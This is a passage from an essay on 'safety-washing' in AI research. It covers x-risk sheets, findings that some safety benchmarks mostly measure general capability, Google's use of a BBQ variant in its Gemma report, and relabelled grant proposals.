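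They also proposed x-risk sheets, questionnaires in which researchers explain how their safety paper bears on existential risk. When a supporter recommended the sheets in the comments under the 2022 forum post, another reader predicted that they would make safety-washing worse. The reader remembered the ethics forms in psychology classes, which most students filled in just before the deadline to justify what they had already decided to do. The supporter's example was a sheet for a paper on predicting world events, in which the researchers argued that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might bring. The reader, who had spent about two years building a forecasting platform before giving it up as irrelevant to alignment, thought that with arguments this abstract, almost any AI paper could be said to reduce existential risk.

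Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims to funders and friends, where nobody can examine them, and that a sheet commits them to a specific explanation that critics can attack. The employee was willing to limit the sheets to papers presented as safety research or used to seek safety funding, so that other researchers would not feel pressure to invent a connection to safety.

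The limit resolves the objector's main fear, but the forecasting example shows how little a sheet can require. Two years later Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, concluded that plausible verbal arguments poorly predict whether a benchmark measures anything beyond general ability. A sheet consists largely of verbal arguments. The request for two measurements is a better safeguard, because a researcher whose method improves robustness only by making the model more accurate would have to publish the numbers that show this.

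### Cases involving companies

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capability work gets labeled as safety work. Papers from safety teams and well-known safety researchers get the label by association, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. Their example of a company is Google, whose report on Gemma, a family of open models, included among its safety results a score on a version of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ's main version leaves out the information needed to answer a question, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The version Google used supplies that information, which makes it a reading test, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with general ability. BBQ's creators had presented this version as a point of comparison. Ren and colleagues describe Google's use of it as a mistake and offer no evidence that anyone at Google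 meant to mislead.

That case concerns bias, and the company with the API plan appealed to human preferences. Neither presented a gain in reliability as a gain in safety, so there is little evidence of this practice. The benchmark studies show that a company could do this, at least with natural distribution shift and the Brier score, but not that any company has. A clear case would also be hard to identify, because a company that advertises fewer errors as greater safety may be right in the engineer's sense of "safety". It misleads people only if they take the claim to cover systems that pursue the wrong goals.

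The evidence about grant applicants is somewhat better, because Open Philanthropy complained in 2017 about relabelled proposals, though nobody outside the organization can tell how many of those were about reliability.
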